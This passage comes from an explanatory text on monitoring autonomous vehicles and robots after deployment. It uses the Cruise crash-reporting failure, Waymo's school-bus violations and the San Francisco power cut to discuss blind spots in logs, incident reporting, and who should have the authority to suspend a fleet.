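Regulators depend on companies to report what happened, and after this collision the reporting failed too. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved, but the information did not reach the company's leaders promptly. Remote staff had also seen the taxi pulling over, but nobody at Cruise interviewed them until more than a week later.

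By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed government officials that day. The briefers planned to rely on a video to show what had happened and did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

Cruise's written report to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA that afternoon also left out the dragging, and the company did not correct this in its next report, ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news stories that held Cruise responsible for the first impact, and found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead. But in a later agreement with prosecutors, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. *Cruise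 Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, lists the terms: a fine of $500,000, a safety compliance programme and annual reports to the prosecutor. CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records* adds that Cruise had to give NHTSA a plan for improving its crash reporting.

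Regulators could require the recording of any serious crash to go directly to them, since a monitor in the taxi can't make a company candid. Cruise's full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., hours before the company briefed any regulator.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around one while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, Texas, the school district reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles that autumn. Waymo changed its software in November, but the district recorded more illegal passes afterwards. In December the company issued a software recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began its own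 inquiry in January 2026.

The failed assumption seems to have been that a car may pass a stopped bus once the way looks clear. The law makes drivers wait because a child may step out from behind the bus.

An on-board monitor might not have helped, because it would have to recognise the same lights and stop sign as the driving software. The cameras on the district's own buses were a more independent source of evidence. A useful indicator would be the number of illegal passes, counted from the bus cameras, for every thousand times a Waymo vehicle meets a stopped bus. The district's recordings showed that the November change had not solved the problem, so Waymo did not have to learn this from a child being hurt.

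### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo taxis stalled at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait.

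The failed assumption was that a remote worker would be free when a car needed one. As in the example of the operator with 20 robots, a single event triggered help requests from many machines at once.

A monitor could easily have detected this, because the queue was on the company's own computers. It would also have needed a planned response, such as taking no new passengers and parking the empty cars once the average wait passes 30 seconds. Simply stopping the cars would not be an adequate plan. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, observes that no response is safe in every situation and that an immediate stop can be dangerous. For example, a car that stops in a junction may hold up a fire engine.

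Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and that it would improve its emergency planning with the city. The first change reduces the load on remote staff but also removes some human checks, so the safety case would need new evidence that the cars can cross dark junctions safely without those checks.

### Facts about people that logs can miss

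The length of a queue is unusually easy to measure. Many other facts about people leave no trace in a machine's records, or a misleading one. The entries here are invented:

| Fact | What the log shows | What may be happening | A better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Staff accept 98% of the system's recommendations | They have stopped checking them | An exercise with planted errors |
| Workload | Each remote worker handles 20 requests an hour | They also answer the phone for another service | A researcher who sits with them for a shift |
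| Workarounds | Every infusion has a prescription on the system | Nurses enter a blank one to make the pump start | Observation on the ward |
| Unreported harm | No injuries this year | A cyclist swerved, fell and told nobody | Hospital records and interviews with local people |

Workarounds can make the figures look better while the situation gets worse. If the pump won't start without a prescription, the share of infusions with a prescription rises to 100%, even if nurses use workarounds to start it.

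People who stop using a system disappear from its data. More than a quarter of the cataract patients whom the telephone assistant Dora tried to reach did not complete a call. An indicator based on completed calls would not measure harm to those patients.

Averages can also hide the risk to a particular group, such as the pedestrians in the imaginary robo-taxi example. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn against this kind of risk transfer in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. A company therefore needs separate indicators for the groups in its safety case, such as wheelchair users, even if the numbers are small.

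### Reports, complaints and field observation

Staff can report incidents that no sensor recorded, if they have time to write the reports and don't expect punishment. The reports must also reach someone who can act on them. Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise talk to its remote staff after a crash because they are the first to see it.

Complaints come from outside the organisation, so they can reveal harm to bystanders. But people complain only if they know whom to contact and think it worthwhile, and an older patient who found Dora confusing may do neither. A phone number on the side of each vehicle would help, and so would surveying a sample of local residents instead of waiting for them to call.

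Field observers can spot workarounds that staff no longer think of as unusual. But observers are expensive, and staff may follow the rules more closely while being watched.

Comparing two of these sources gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose that in one month hospital staff report 20 near misses with the medicine robot, and observers covering the same wards record 15, of which 5 are also in the staff reports. The staff reported a third of the events that the observers saw. If they reported a third of all events, the total is about

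$$\frac{20 \times 15}{5} = 60$$

The two lists together contain 30 different events, so about half of the estimated total of 60 is missing from both. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If dramatic events are more likely to appear in both, the true total is higher.

### Who should be able to suspend the system?

When an assumption fails, someone has to decide whether the system keeps running. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who or what deals with an autonomous system that has left its specified environment. The medicine robot's software can handle a child who runs too fast, but a ward manager should be able to withdraw the robot throughout visiting hours without asking the manufacturer.

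Some problems are visible only across a fleet, so nobody at the scene can judge them. A company needs a safety officer who can ground the fleet and whose pay does not depend on the number of journeys. A regulator needs the same power because the company still has a financial interest in continuing. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the collision, having learned of the dragging from another government agency.

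The people at risk may have good evidence that a system is unsafe but no authority to stop it. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school until it had fixed the fault, but Waymo refused. A city's operating permit could give a school district the right to demand a temporary pause near its buses, with a regulator reviewing the decision within days. Waymo would lose some journeys if the pause proved unnecessary, but delaying a necessary pause could lead to a child's death.

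*In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, divides the work between public bodies and companies. The regulator for vehicles in use develops safety targets in consultation with the manufacturer, compares the fleet's record with those targets and with its past performance, and imposes new requirements. Agreeing the thresholds for suspension before launch would make it harder for a company to argue later that a bad month was due to chance.

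Suspending the robot can also cause harm. A woman who relies on the care robot still needs help if she falls while it is out of service, so the provider should give her a pendant alarm before switching it off. Whoever restarts the robot should have evidence that the repair worked, and should not be the person who repaired it.
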